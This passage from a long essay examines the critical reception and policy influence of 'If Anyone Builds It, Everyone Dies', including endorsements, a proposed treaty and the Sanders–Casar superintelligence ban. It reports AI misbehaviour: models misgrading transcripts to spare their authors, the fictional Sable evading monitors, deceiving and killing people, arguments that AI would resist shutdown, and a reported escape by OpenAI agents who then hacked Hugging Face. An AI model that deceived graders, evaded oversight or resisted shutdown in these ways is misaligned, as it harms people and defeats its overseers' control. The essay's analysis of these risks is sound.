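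Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objects to an earlier step, saying the book never shows that a capable AI must want anything at all. The authors answer that training favours systems which pursue goals, because they do better on many tests. The reviewer later partly conceded the point because of an experiment by Anthropic. Researchers asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a negative grade would get the transcript's author punished. The models gave positive grades about 74 per cent of the time. When the researchers said that positive grades would bring the punishment, the figure fell to 3 per cent. The models seem to have wanted to spare the author, or at least acted as if they did, though the task didn't ask them to. That preference is still far from a lasting ambition to control the world.

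### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with almost any goal would have a better use for the Earth than keeping people on it. In their view, it would be no more likely to choose a world of flourishing humans than people are to make sure their houses contain a prime number of stones. They reject several reasons why it might spare people, including that people could be useful, make good trading partners or serve as pets. Transformer's *Book Review* found no convincing explanation of why humans keep monkeys around, even though getting rid of them might suit human aims better.

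The middle of the book tells a story in which humanity loses. A company called DeepAI runs its new system, Sable, on all its processors at once to solve hard mathematical problems. Sable starts to think in a form its monitors don't recognise, and uses what it knows about training to pass its aims on to the version DeepAI sells. Copies of that version steal cryptocurrency, rent computers and recruit lonely people who believe Sable is their boyfriend. They then release a virus that seems like a mild cold but gives each victim an average of twelve kinds of cancer. Desperate for cures, governments and companies give AI more and more computing power, until Sable no longer needs humans.

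Alexander recommends the book but dislikes Sable's story. He thinks the authors invented a method of "parallel scaling" that happens to justify every point on which they disagree with moderates like him. He also finds the hacking and the plague unnecessary, because each dramatic twist gives a doubtful reader another excuse to stop believing the story. In *AI 2027*, a forecast he worked on, companies and governments instead gradually hand control of the economy to a misaligned AI because doing so makes money.

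Bensinger replies that the authors based Sable's big run on a real system, OpenAI's o3, which had recently done well on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI. Alexander's complaint still seems right for an audience of officials, who are more familiar with institutions giving up control for convenience than with molecular machines defeating them. The story is valuable because it shows people losing to a system that isn't yet vastly superhuman, a point Collier's review largely overlooks.

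### One chance

Collier's most important objection is to the book's claim that "humanity only gets one shot at the real test". She thinks this depends on a fast takeoff, which would leave no time to learn from mistakes, and she found only two sentences on that idea, both in the introduction. If AI improves gradually, she argues, engineers will get many chances. Yudkowsky, like Bostrom, once predicted that AI would pass from village idiot to genius almost at once, but she points out that it has already spent plenty of time in between.

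Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, answers Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He says the argument doesn't need a fast takeoff. Astronomers may know a great deal about spacecraft and still discover an asteroid so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Similarly, engineers could spend years learning from weak systems and still have no experience with one that is able to take over. Bensinger compares this to a general who receives one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, but the general's good behaviour while he is too weak for a coup is little evidence of what he will do once he could win one.

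These replies show that a first failure could be the last, but not that the first attempt would probably fail. Harms concedes that a long period of practice might make success more likely, and MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that practice, with help from AI that isn't yet superhuman, wouldn't be enough. Bensinger had already argued that nobody can be sure progress will stay smooth, and that it would be wrong to gamble everyone's lives on it. That is a good argument for caution, but it does little to justify odds of 95 per cent or more.

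Suppose, for illustration, that the argument has four steps, each depending on the ones before. To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, a reader must give each step nearly 99 per cent. At 90 per cent per step, confidence in the conclusion falls to 66 per cent, and at 60 per cent it falls to 13. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that disaster can come by many routes, so an error in one version of the story wouldn't prevent it. Alexander thinks it is hard to get the chance of the full nightmare within ten years below 5 or 10 per cent, and puts his overall estimate of doom at under 25 per cent. MacAskill's range for a dangerous but not hopeless situation is 1 to 40 per cent. Most governments would take drastic precautions against a 13 per cent chance of extinction if they believed it, so an official could reject the claim in the book's title and still accept that the danger is urgent.

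### A treaty against superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares think precautions would not be enough, and want the leading powers to sign a treaty that stops further progress towards superintelligence. Under it, nobody could own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight such chips cost over $200,000, and the largest training runs in 2025 used tens of thousands of chips. The treaty would also ban research into more efficient training, because otherwise eight chips might one day be enough to build superintelligence. The signatories would enforce the treaty against outsiders, with military strikes on data centres if necessary, even if the target threatened nuclear retaliation.

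The ban would allow existing chatbots and specialised medical systems. It would last for decades, during which scientists might try to make people intelligent enough to solve the alignment problem.

Collier reports that more mainstream AI safety organisations think such policies can't be implemented and would "tank the global economy" if they were. Harms finds the economic claim strange, since few people keep $200,000 worth of processors at home and companies could keep using the AI they already have. He is right that giving up future growth is different from making people poorer, but firms that had invested heavily in expected progress would suffer.

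Alexander has more confidence in the monitoring, because countries have run arms-control systems before, but he thinks it would be difficult to get them to agree. He compares the book's detailed rules to "socialists debating what jobs they'll each have in the commune after the Revolution". MacAskill adds that a badly designed pause could let the slower companies catch up with the leaders, leaving more of them racing when it ended. He prefers to try many partial measures at once.

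Yudkowsky and Soares think countries could agree to a ban because leaders in China, Russia and the United States all want to stay alive, as they did during the Cold War. They ask powerful readers to state publicly their willingness to accept a treaty if others do, so that no country has to stop alone. Bensinger thinks that calling a proposal unrealistic can make it so. But the Cold War comparison has a weakness. Political leaders then had seen what happened to Hiroshima, while leaders now must accept most of the book's argument before the shared interest in a ban becomes obvious. For officials who aren't persuaded, Yudkowsky and Soares recommend at least building the means to pause later, such as a way to track chips. People with moderate views could support this more easily than the book's other proposals.

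### A short book with a blunt title

MIRI designed nearly everything about the book to reach people who wouldn't read the authors' blog posts. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares says it is about 60,000 words long. He and his colleagues spent more than a year cutting and simplifying it. One helper suggested recommending it to friends as a book that both "your representative and your mother" could understand. To keep it short, the authors put many of their answers to objections on a website, which partly explains Collier's complaint about missing arguments.

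Soares thought many people were worried about AI but even more worried about sounding alarmist. He hoped the book would make it normal to voice worries about AI. A blunt title suited that aim better than a cautious one, and MIRI staff also thought it would make praise from respected people more surprising and so more valuable.

He began asking for preorders in May, four months before publication. Preorders count towards a book's first-week sales, which determine its place on the bestseller lists. They also influence how many copies the publisher prints and how prominently shops display them. The publishers told him that 10,000 preorders would give the book a good chance of making the list and that 20,000 would be a big deal. People who had preordered could attend a question-and-answer session. MIRI discouraged supporters from buying copies just to inflate the figures, though it was happy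 for them to buy five or ten for friends.

Soares also asked readers with famous friends to help find endorsements, ideally before 30 May so that the publisher could print them on the book. On publication day MIRI added a draft treaty with notes to the book's website, and later expanded it into a draft international agreement. This gave officials persuaded by the book a text to comment on, which Bostrom had never offered. But a legislator couldn't introduce a treaty as a bill, and MIRI wrote in late 2025 that it was only beginning to develop measures that politicians could use directly.

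Yudkowsky and Soares promoted the book to both sides of American politics. Yudkowsky talked to Ezra Klein, a liberal columnist at *The New York Times*, and Soares appeared on *War Room*, the programme of Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. *The Atlantic* printed part of the second chapter in the same month as Becker's hostile review. MIRI also wrote discussion questions for reading groups and said it would consider supplying them with copies.

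### What the endorsers endorsed

An unusual number of people who had worked in national security praised the book. They included Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center; Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security; R.P. Eddy and Fiona Hill, who had both held senior posts at the White House's National Security Council; and Jon Wolfsthal, who had advised President Obama on nuclear weapons. Ben Bernanke, who ran the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, also endorsed it.

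All of these people had left those government posts before they endorsed the book. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, also gave the manuscript to members of Congress, executive-branch officials and their staff. Many declined to comment publicly, often after praising it in private.

The wording of endorsements varies a great deal, as a selection from MIRI's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025) shows:

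| Endorser | What the endorsement says | Accepts the book's conclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Fiona Hill, former White House official | Calls the book an "eloquent and urgent plea" to avoid self-annihilation | Largely |
| Jaan Tallinn, Skype programmer and donor | Calls it the "definitive book" on resisting the urge to build superintelligence | Largely |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | Calls it a "thought-provoking scenario" that helps to bring out critical risks | Doesn't say |
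| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | Recommends it for understanding why many people think superintelligence uniquely risky | Doesn't say |
| Joan Feigenbaum, computer scientist at Yale | Recommends it to people debating whether and how to regulate AI | Doesn't say |

Scott Alexander also endorsed the book, although his estimate of the danger is a fraction of the authors'. The security expert Bruce Schneier endorsed it too, but he had written in June 2023 that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He may have changed his mind, or he may have thought a book he disagreed with was worth reading.

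These endorsements belong on the second step of the five-step scale, with Musk's tweet about *Superintelligence*. Hill's is stronger evidence than most that the endorser read the book, because she restates its argument that a superintelligence would not need humanity and would have ample means to eliminate it. None of the endorsers in the table connects the book to anything they did or planned to do.

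A MIRI employee said it mostly sent copies to people whose endorsement would help, without knowing whether they would like the book. The employee said they had expected Bernanke, Shanahan and Spaulding to disagree with it. Some people never replied. The number who received the manuscript is unconfirmed, so nobody outside MIRI can calculate what share of them approved. On the forum where Bourgon announced the endorsements, critics argued that a determined publicist can find praise for almost any book. Others replied that people in AI safety had tried for years to get endorsements like these and failed.

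Personal connections also helped the book spread. One of its supporters played board games online every week with an economist's son and gave him an advance copy. The son liked it enough to recommend it to Bernanke. Rachel Carson's agent had similarly sent out proofs of *Silent Spring*.

### Rank, reviews and cost

The book reached number 7 on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, according to MIRI. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that it reached number 8 among nonfiction titles on Apple Books and number 2 in Britain. A rank depends on what else is selling that week, and no reliable count of copies sold is public. The 10,000 and 20,000 figures Soares mentioned were targets. MIRI said on publication day that translations were in progress, but the number that have appeared is unconfirmed.

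Reviewers disagreed sharply. *The Guardian* and *The Times* of London found the book clear and alarming, and *The New Yorker* put it on a list of the year's best. *The New York Times* compared it to a Scientology manual. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, advised readers of *The Times Literary Supplement* to take it with "an immense amount of salt", though he found the subject worrying.

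MIRI wrote in late 2025 that the costs of producing and promoting the book had "far exceeded any income", and that it had always meant the book as an alarm. It didn't publish those costs separately. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in total that year, similar to earlier years, so it seems to have paid for the campaign mostly by cutting back on other work. It also launched its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. When a potential donor asked how MIRI knew which of its projects had succeeded, an employee replied that the book "feels like a slam dunk".

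### Does near-certainty persuade officials?

When Alexander was handing out grants for AI safety, he asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of more conventional groups, and it answered that it had "moral clarity". He observes that moderates and MIRI both believe what they say, and that each side also thinks its own message is better publicity. Moderates expect officials to trust people who sound measured, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful phrasing. Arc quotes Soares as saying that people in a car heading for a cliff shout at the driver to stop rather than start a discussion of "gravity risk".

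The book's title didn't frighten off Shanahan or Bernanke. MIRI says that its conversations with policymakers became much more productive in the year the book came out, and that some members of Congress, whom it doesn't name, told it the book had influenced their thinking. Yudkowsky has also judged an unlikely audience correctly before, with a long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction that he wrote to teach people how to reason. Alexander still meets students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who privately admit that it led them to work on AI safety.

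The best evidence on the other side is an anecdote from MacAskill. In 2024 he tried to interest a potential donor who took the danger seriously and could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. The conversation failed because the donor assumed that "AI safety" meant stopping AI and thought that was stupid. MacAskill guesses that this assumption came largely from an article Yudkowsky had written for *TIME*. He also fears that people who accept the book's odds but expect no treaty will conclude that nothing else is worth doing.

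Alexander worries more specifically about the passage on bombing data centres. Arms-control agreements often rest on a threat of force, but hostile critics can use this passage to claim that Yudkowsky wants a nuclear war. That would make it dangerous for an official to praise the book. The style may put off other readers before they reach that passage. Transformer's reviewer called the writing "unbearably smug and self-satisfied".

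Mowshowitz describes a related dispute in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A critic who broadly accepted the first two parts of the book wanted Yudkowsky and Soares to propose only what politicians would already consider, arguing that even a 1 per cent reduction in the risk is worth having. Mowshowitz replies that this makes sense only if such measures would substantially improve humanity's chances, and Yudkowsky and Soares think they wouldn't. The dispute over tone is therefore partly about the size of the danger, which evidence about persuasion can't settle.

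The rest of the disagreement is open to evidence, but each side's evidence so far is weak. MIRI's account of its meetings comes from a fundraising appeal. MacAskill describes only one donor, who was reacting to an article published before the book. Most of the endorsements in the table stop short of the claim that everyone will die, so they are better evidence that respectable people tolerated the book's bluntness than that it convinced them. The officials who praised the book privately and then kept quiet fit either view. They could be the people Soares hoped to free from the fear of sounding alarmist, or people who would have spoken up for a more moderate book.

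A fair test would give similar groups of congressional staff two versions of the same text, one claiming near-certainty and the other a risk of perhaps 20 per cent, and see which group asked for more meetings or supported more measures. MIRI hadn't published anything like this by the end of 2025, though it said it wanted to hire somebody to measure which arguments were working.

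## September 2025 to December 2026: the book in Congress and other legislatures

In January 2026, four months after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy at a congressional hearing and recommended it. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders, who had met both authors, proposed a law against building superintelligence. These are the two best-documented cases of the book or its authors reaching a serving legislator. But Sherman had been giving similar warnings for two decades, and Sanders gave other reasons for his bill.

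### Brad Sherman and the book's title

Sherman, a Democrat from Los Angeles, complained that AI companies weren't really thinking about the problem the book describes, and added that the title was all people needed to know. His exact words are unconfirmed because they come from a viewer's rough transcript of the video. The hearing was probably the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), on 14 January. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can win such a race, so choosing their book challenged the hearing's premise.

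Sherman was warning of the danger long before the book came out. Sherman (2007), in *Congressman Sherman Speech on Artificial Intelligence*, called "engineered intelligence" a more explosive issue than the spread of nuclear weapons. He described intelligent computers helping people to build more intelligent ones, which is the feedback loop behind Bostrom's fast takeoff. He also dismissed the idea that a malevolent computer is harmless while it stays in a box, arguing that somebody would help it in return for "a good stock tip". He last updated the text in October 2013, before *Superintelligence* came out. Sherman (2019), in *Statement for the Committee on Science, Space, & Technology*, opened with the same passages.

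Sherman also disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether a capable machine would resist being switched off. They expect it would, based on instrumental convergence. In 2007 Sherman took comfort in the idea that a computer could be brilliant without being ambitious, by which he meant wanting to survive and to change the world to ensure its survival. He said his washing machine didn't care whether he turned it off, but his pet mouse did. He thought engineers could leave ambition out, and he had urged DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to design computers that way.

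He still held this view in June 2026, when he gave a graduation address at the University of California, Los Angeles. Brad Sherman's office published the full text as *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later* (2026). He told the students that AI "may remain a tool and not become a creature". He then asked them to look at the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and said its authors expect a self-aware AI to find people annoying and threatening and quickly get rid of them.

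That is a poor summary. Yudkowsky and Soares mainly fear a machine that is indifferent to people and has another use for the planet, and it wouldn't need to be self-aware or annoyed. Sherman may have simplified the book for a graduation crowd, or he may have read little of it.

His own bill also draws more on his old speeches than on the book. He told the students that he had recently introduced the most important legislation of his career, which would fund research on a "small box on top of the big box". The big box is the AI, and the small one would monitor it for self-awareness, ambition or a survival instinct and prevent them. He had recommended the same project to DARPA nearly twenty years earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a superintelligence to get past such a monitor, as their fictional Sable does.

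Sherman used the book symbolically, citing it for a position he already held. He had warned about AI in 2005, 2007 and 2019, and would almost certainly have done so in 2026 without the book. It did let him show a bestseller to colleagues who had ignored his speeches. The hearing was also useful to the book's supporters, some of whom first learned of Sherman's long interest in the subject when he held up the book.

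### What members of Congress told MIRI

The claim in MIRI's fundraising appeal that the book influenced some members of Congress is much harder to check. A public statement from a named member saying so would reach the fourth step on the five-step scale. MIRI gives no names and no number, so nobody else can check what these members used to think, whether they read the book or heard a summary from MIRI's staff, or how they have voted since. Politicians also often compliment their visitors. MIRI itself cautioned that "it remains to be seen how much this translates into action".

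Some of these members may have been worried before the book came out. Three months earlier, in June 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) held a hearing on AI. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, opened by comparing the competition with China to the space race. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* reports that members of both parties wanted America to lead but asked how to balance speed against safety. Several also brought up artificial general intelligence and the danger of losing control of it.

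The book's website offers readers a template letter asking their representatives to support an international ban on superintelligence. The number of people who have sent it and its effect on anyone in Congress are unconfirmed.

### Bernie Sanders hears the argument in person

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, was also discussing loss of control before the book appeared. In a July 2025 interview with the technology website Gizmodo, mostly about jobs and inequality, he said that "very, very knowledgeable people" feared humans wouldn't be able to control AI. He said he had spoken to one of them, whom he didn't name, by phone two hours earlier.

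For several months after the book was published, Sanders talked mainly about work and wealth. Bowden's *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development* reports a CNN interview from December 2025 in which he asked how people without jobs would feed their families. In February 2026 he visited California to meet technology executives. Gambino's *‘Slow this thing down’* reports that he told an audience at Stanford he still wanted a moratorium on new data centres, to protect workers while politicians caught up.

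Sanders also went to Berkeley, probably on the same trip, and talked to Yudkowsky, Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*. He posted a video of the conversation in March. yomoyomo (2026), a Japanese columnist, recounts it in a review of the book's translation. When Sanders asked for the worst case, Yudkowsky answered that AI would eventually become so powerful that it no longer needed people and would discard them. Sanders asked what "discard" meant, and Yudkowsky told him to assume that everyone dies. Kokotajlo compared this to people driving other species extinct by destroying their habitat, without meaning to kill them.

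One of Sanders's staff asked why people couldn't just switch the machine off. Yudkowsky replied that an AI would be an intelligent opponent. He said it wouldn't kill people while it still needed them to run the power stations, and it would notice if they were preparing to shut it down. Soares thought there was no chance that the world would have the means to stop AI safely by the time it became a threat.

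These arguments come from the book, and Sanders heard them from its authors. He may already have known the answers to his questions, since he was making a video for the public, though they sound as if he is hearing the argument for the first time. The meeting doesn't show that the book was necessary for Sanders to learn the arguments or for its authors to meet him. Kokotajlo was there because of a forecast that he and his colleagues had published free online.

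Extinction became much more prominent in Sanders's events after the trip. On 29 April he held a panel at the Capitol with Max Tegmark, the AI researcher David Krueger and, by video, two Chinese experts. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) reports that Sanders cited the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence 2023 statement and complained that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat. Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, and all four panelists thought such warnings were not exaggerated. Tegmark told the audience to visit the Washington zoo and see whether the smartest species was in the cages.

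Sanders is not known to have said publicly that he has read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When he called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech on 2 December 2026, he said he was no expert but listened to experts. According to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*, he then quoted Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk. Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech* also lists Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. Press reports of the speech mention neither the book nor its authors.

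Sanders had good reason to choose those names even if Yudkowsky had persuaded him, because a senator arguing that the danger is real is more convincing if he quotes a Nobel laureate and the heads of the companies than two writers with no academic post or product. He clearly used the argument, which is the third step on the scale, but the record links his use of it to conversations, not to a book.

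### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which covers any AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" and any AI able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

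*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's office, lists the bill's main provisions. They overlap only partly with what Yudkowsky and Soares want.

| | Treaty proposed in the book | Bill announced by Sanders and Casar |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | Nobody may own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring | Nobody may develop or deploy superintelligent AI, and other advanced development pauses |
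| Duration | Decades, until people can solve the alignment problem | The ban is permanent; the pause ends when a new federal regulator has rules and a review process |
| Who enforces it | The countries that sign | A new cabinet-level agency |
| Punishment | Military strikes on data centres outside the treaty, as a last resort | Up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies |
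| Other countries | The treaty comes first, so that no country has to stop alone | The United States stops first and seeks agreements, with export controls as one tool |

They differ most in what each would measure. Inspectors can count chips before anyone trains a system on them, but they can't easily tell in advance whether a planned system will surpass people across most domains. The book argues that finding out afterwards would be too late. The pause makes up for this while it lasts, but once it ends, the new agency would have to recognise dangerous abilities in time. One of the agency's duties would be to supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence", which Yudkowsky and Soares don't believe people could carry out if the system resisted.

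Sanders and Casar's bill is stricter in one respect, because its ban has no end date. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, which the book treats as especially dangerous.

Yudkowsky and Soares would recognise the bill's purpose, and they had explained their case to one of its sponsors six months earlier. But a ban on superintelligence backed by an international agreement is also a fairly obvious response for anyone who accepts the danger, and Sanders heard similar advice from Tegmark. Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) reports that Sanders used Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev as his example when he called for a treaty at the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human Assembly on 15 September. Drafts of the bill or emails between staff might show whether anyone worked from the book or from MIRI's draft treaty, but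 none are public.

Sanders's office gave more recent reasons for the bill. It cited companies whose AI systems had broken into other firms' computers, and promises by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop development if they could no longer make it safe. The bill would hold the three companies to those promises. It hadn't passed by December, and Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that Sanders planned to reintroduce it in the session starting in January 2027.

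### What else alarmed Congress in 2026

Members of Congress had several other reasons to worry about AI in 2026, and the dates help to separate them.

| Cause | When | What lawmakers did |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and data centres | Throughout the period | Sanders's calls for a data-centre moratorium from December 2025 |
| Attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | July 2026 | The Sanders and Casar bill on 3 September; Senate inquiries the following week |
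| Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic | 8 September 2026 | Proposals from members of both parties within days |

Anger about jobs and data centres came first and involved the most voters. Representative Chellie Pingree, a Democrat from Maine, told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that people who lose their jobs will ask their representative "what the hell are you doing about me?" In his December speech, Sanders said voters in 46 of 47 communities had chosen to block or limit new data centres. This pressure explains why he took up AI and kept returning to it, but it doesn't explain a ban on superintelligence, because a moratorium on construction or a tax on automation would address those complaints more directly.

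The July attack was much closer to the book's subject. More than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bernie Sanders's office quoted some of the messages, including "We should obey collective", and pointed out that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The attack is the best explanation for the timing of Sanders's bill, which he announced less than two months later, but it can't have started his concern about extinction, since he held his panel in April.

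To readers of the book, the attack also looked like a small part of Sable's story, with software whose copies helped it escape and worked with it towards an aim nobody had given it. People who hadn't read the book could find the attack just as alarming. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse (2026) attributes lawmakers' growing fear of losing control of AI to such incidents.

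Coxon, an AI researcher, announced on 8 September that he had left Anthropic because he no longer thought anyone could develop AI safely. Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* quotes him as saying that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger, his colleague, publicly agreed and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within ten years. Sanders and Casar, who had announced their bill five days earlier, immediately cited Coxon in support of it.

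He had a much greater effect on everyone else. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that the next day Representative Ro Khanna called for a federal agency and "kill switches" to shut down dangerous systems. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the committee responsible for technology, said on a television talk show, "This is scary stuff." That week Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also wrote to Sam Altman about an attack in July, so the resignation seems to have drawn attention to it. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency".

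Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, attributed the reaction to the fact that most politicians had never heard from a researcher before. But some senators had heard Bengio and Russell testify in 2023. Coxon had an advantage because he had just given up a job at one of the leading companies. He also said that the people who build this technology say it may kill us, a claim politicians could repeat without having to defend the reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares had published a stronger claim, with all their reasons, almost exactly a year earlier, and nothing comparable happened in Congress that autumn.

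The experts Sanders invited to brief senators privately on 16 September reflected the same preference for insiders and recent events. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) names Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Tegmark had written a popular book, but it was nine years old by then. After the briefing, he said that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*).

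By December there were more causes. Common Dreams reports that Sanders gave his emergency speech after Amodei announced that Anthropic was halting work on its most advanced models for fear of losing control of them. Sanders himself pointed to recent breakdowns in air travel, banking and email.

The book may still have made a modest contribution. A senator's aide who had read it in 2025 would have understood the July attack faster than one who hadn't, and some of the insiders who spoke out in September may have read Yudkowsky for years, though what Coxon had read is unconfirmed. But most of the members of Congress who spoke up did so only after the attack and a resignation. If the book had been a main cause of their alarm, more of them should have spoken up in the months after it appeared.

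### Two surveys of Congress

On 16 January 2026, two days after the hearing at which Sherman probably held up the book, a blogger published *What Washington Says About AGI*, an attempt to find out what every member of Congress had said about AI. The blogger used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for each member's public statements, then GPT-4o to score each member on how seriously they took artificial general intelligence, how worried they were about a risk to all humanity, and how far they thought about AI as a contest with China. The project cost about $300.

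Claude found no substantial quotations on AI from 151 members. Among the rest, only about 20 seemed to take general AI seriously. The blogger names 21: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Sanders. Seven of the 21, six of them Republicans, showed little concern about safety and worried mainly about losing to China. So a politician can accept that very powerful AI is coming and conclude that America should build it faster. The members most worried about extinction were mostly Democrats, though there were too few for a firm conclusion.

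Some of the worried members had learned about AI from sources other than the book. Bill Foster of Illinois is a physicist who programmed neural networks in the 1990s, Ted Lieu of California has a degree in computer science, and Don Beyer of Virginia was studying for a master's degree in machine learning at age 75. Three others on the list, Raja Krishnamoorthi, Nathaniel Moran and Jill Tokuda, had attended the June 2025 House hearing, before the book came out.

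The method has obvious weaknesses, since language models can miss statements and misquote the ones they find, and the blogger admits to at least one minor mistake. The scores, which another model assigned, are noisy, although the blogger checked some and found them reasonable. A reader who works in politics pointed out that members often say they are concerned about something and then vote against every bill on it. The main problem for judging the book's influence is that the survey covers a single moment and doesn't record what anyone had read. The blogger published all the quotations, so a researcher could sort them by date and see whether more members began to mention extinction after September 2025.

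NOTUS surveyed Congress in 2026 and got a much more partisan result. Its reporter sorted 256 members by hand, using their statements and bills, and classed nearly 70 per cent of Republicans as generally positive about AI and nearly 60 per cent of Democrats as generally critical. The two surveys are compatible, because a member can be critical of AI over electricity bills without believing that it will ever match a human mind.

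Unlike the blogger, the NOTUS reporter also emailed every member to check the result. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements. So many Democratic press officers objected to the word "critical" that the reporter moved a dozen members to the "mixed" category. One of them, Dave Min of California, had warned of "a revolution on our hands" at a meeting, then sent a statement praising AI's "tremendous innovation". A survey based on his first remark would have overstated how worried he was willing to appear.

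### Britain and Canada

Legislators in Britain heard about superintelligence mainly from ControlAI, a non-profit that asks all of them for meetings. ControlAI reports that it began with unsolicited messages and that a year later more than 110 lawmakers recognised superintelligence as a threat to national security. It says many had never heard of the risk before the meeting and left as supporters. If that is accurate, neither this book nor the earlier ones had reached those lawmakers.

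According to ControlAI (2026), one of these supporters, a member of its coalition, had submitted an amendment to a cybersecurity bill by March 2026. The amendment describes superintelligent AI as able to "escape human oversight". Submitting an amendment is easy, and whether Parliament adopted this one is unconfirmed.

ControlAI's campaign also allows a rough comparison of written appeals and meetings. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that British subscribers to the group's mailing list had sent more than 10,000 emails, which by themselves won over perhaps five to ten members of Parliament. That is at least 1,000 emails per supporter. Briefings won over most of the other supporters. These figures come from the campaign's own data and don't show how many supporters later acted, but they fit the pattern in Washington, where Sanders learned from conversations.

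In Canada, a committee of the House of Commons invited MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, to testify in late 2025, a couple of months after the book came out. MIRI lists the invitation among its achievements for the year but doesn't say whether the book led to it. ControlAI has also briefed Canadian members. No member of either parliament is confirmed to have named the book in a debate or committee.

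### Trump renames artificial intelligence

President Donald Trump did more than any legislator to spread the word "superintelligence". He told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the word "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake" and that "super" would replace it in American documents. "We will only encourage superintelligence," he said. The next day, Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence.

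A week later Trump signed the order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI", except in laws and older documents. The Hindustan Times printed the text in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The order's statement of purpose praises the technology's "limitless opportunities" and mentions no dangers. The newspaper describes the change as an attempt to improve AI's reputation when many Americans blamed it for lost jobs and higher electricity prices.

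Bostrom used "superintelligence" for a kind of machine that might never exist. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains that Trump's order gives the term the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, so a program that suggests films counts as super intelligence under the order.

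*Superintelligence* helped make the word familiar, but by 2023 OpenAI's leaders were using it too, and Trump more likely picked it up from the industry than from the book. He had nearly two dozen technology executives to lunch at the White House on the day he signed the order. Common Dreams concluded from his UN speech that he didn't know the word had a specific meaning, though he may have known and not cared.

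The new usage makes Sanders and Casar's job harder. Their bill defines the term itself, so it would work in court whatever federal agencies call their software. But a voter who hears that Congress wants to ban superintelligence could reasonably think it means to ban ChatGPT. The order also required Trump's science adviser to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days, by 28 November. It is unconfirmed whether he did.

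Agencies have already started using "super intelligence" for ordinary products. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the White House applied the term to America.gov, a website that uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to answer questions about government services. The administration planned to add passport renewals to the site by the end of the year.

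## 2014 to 2026: what the books did to public opinion

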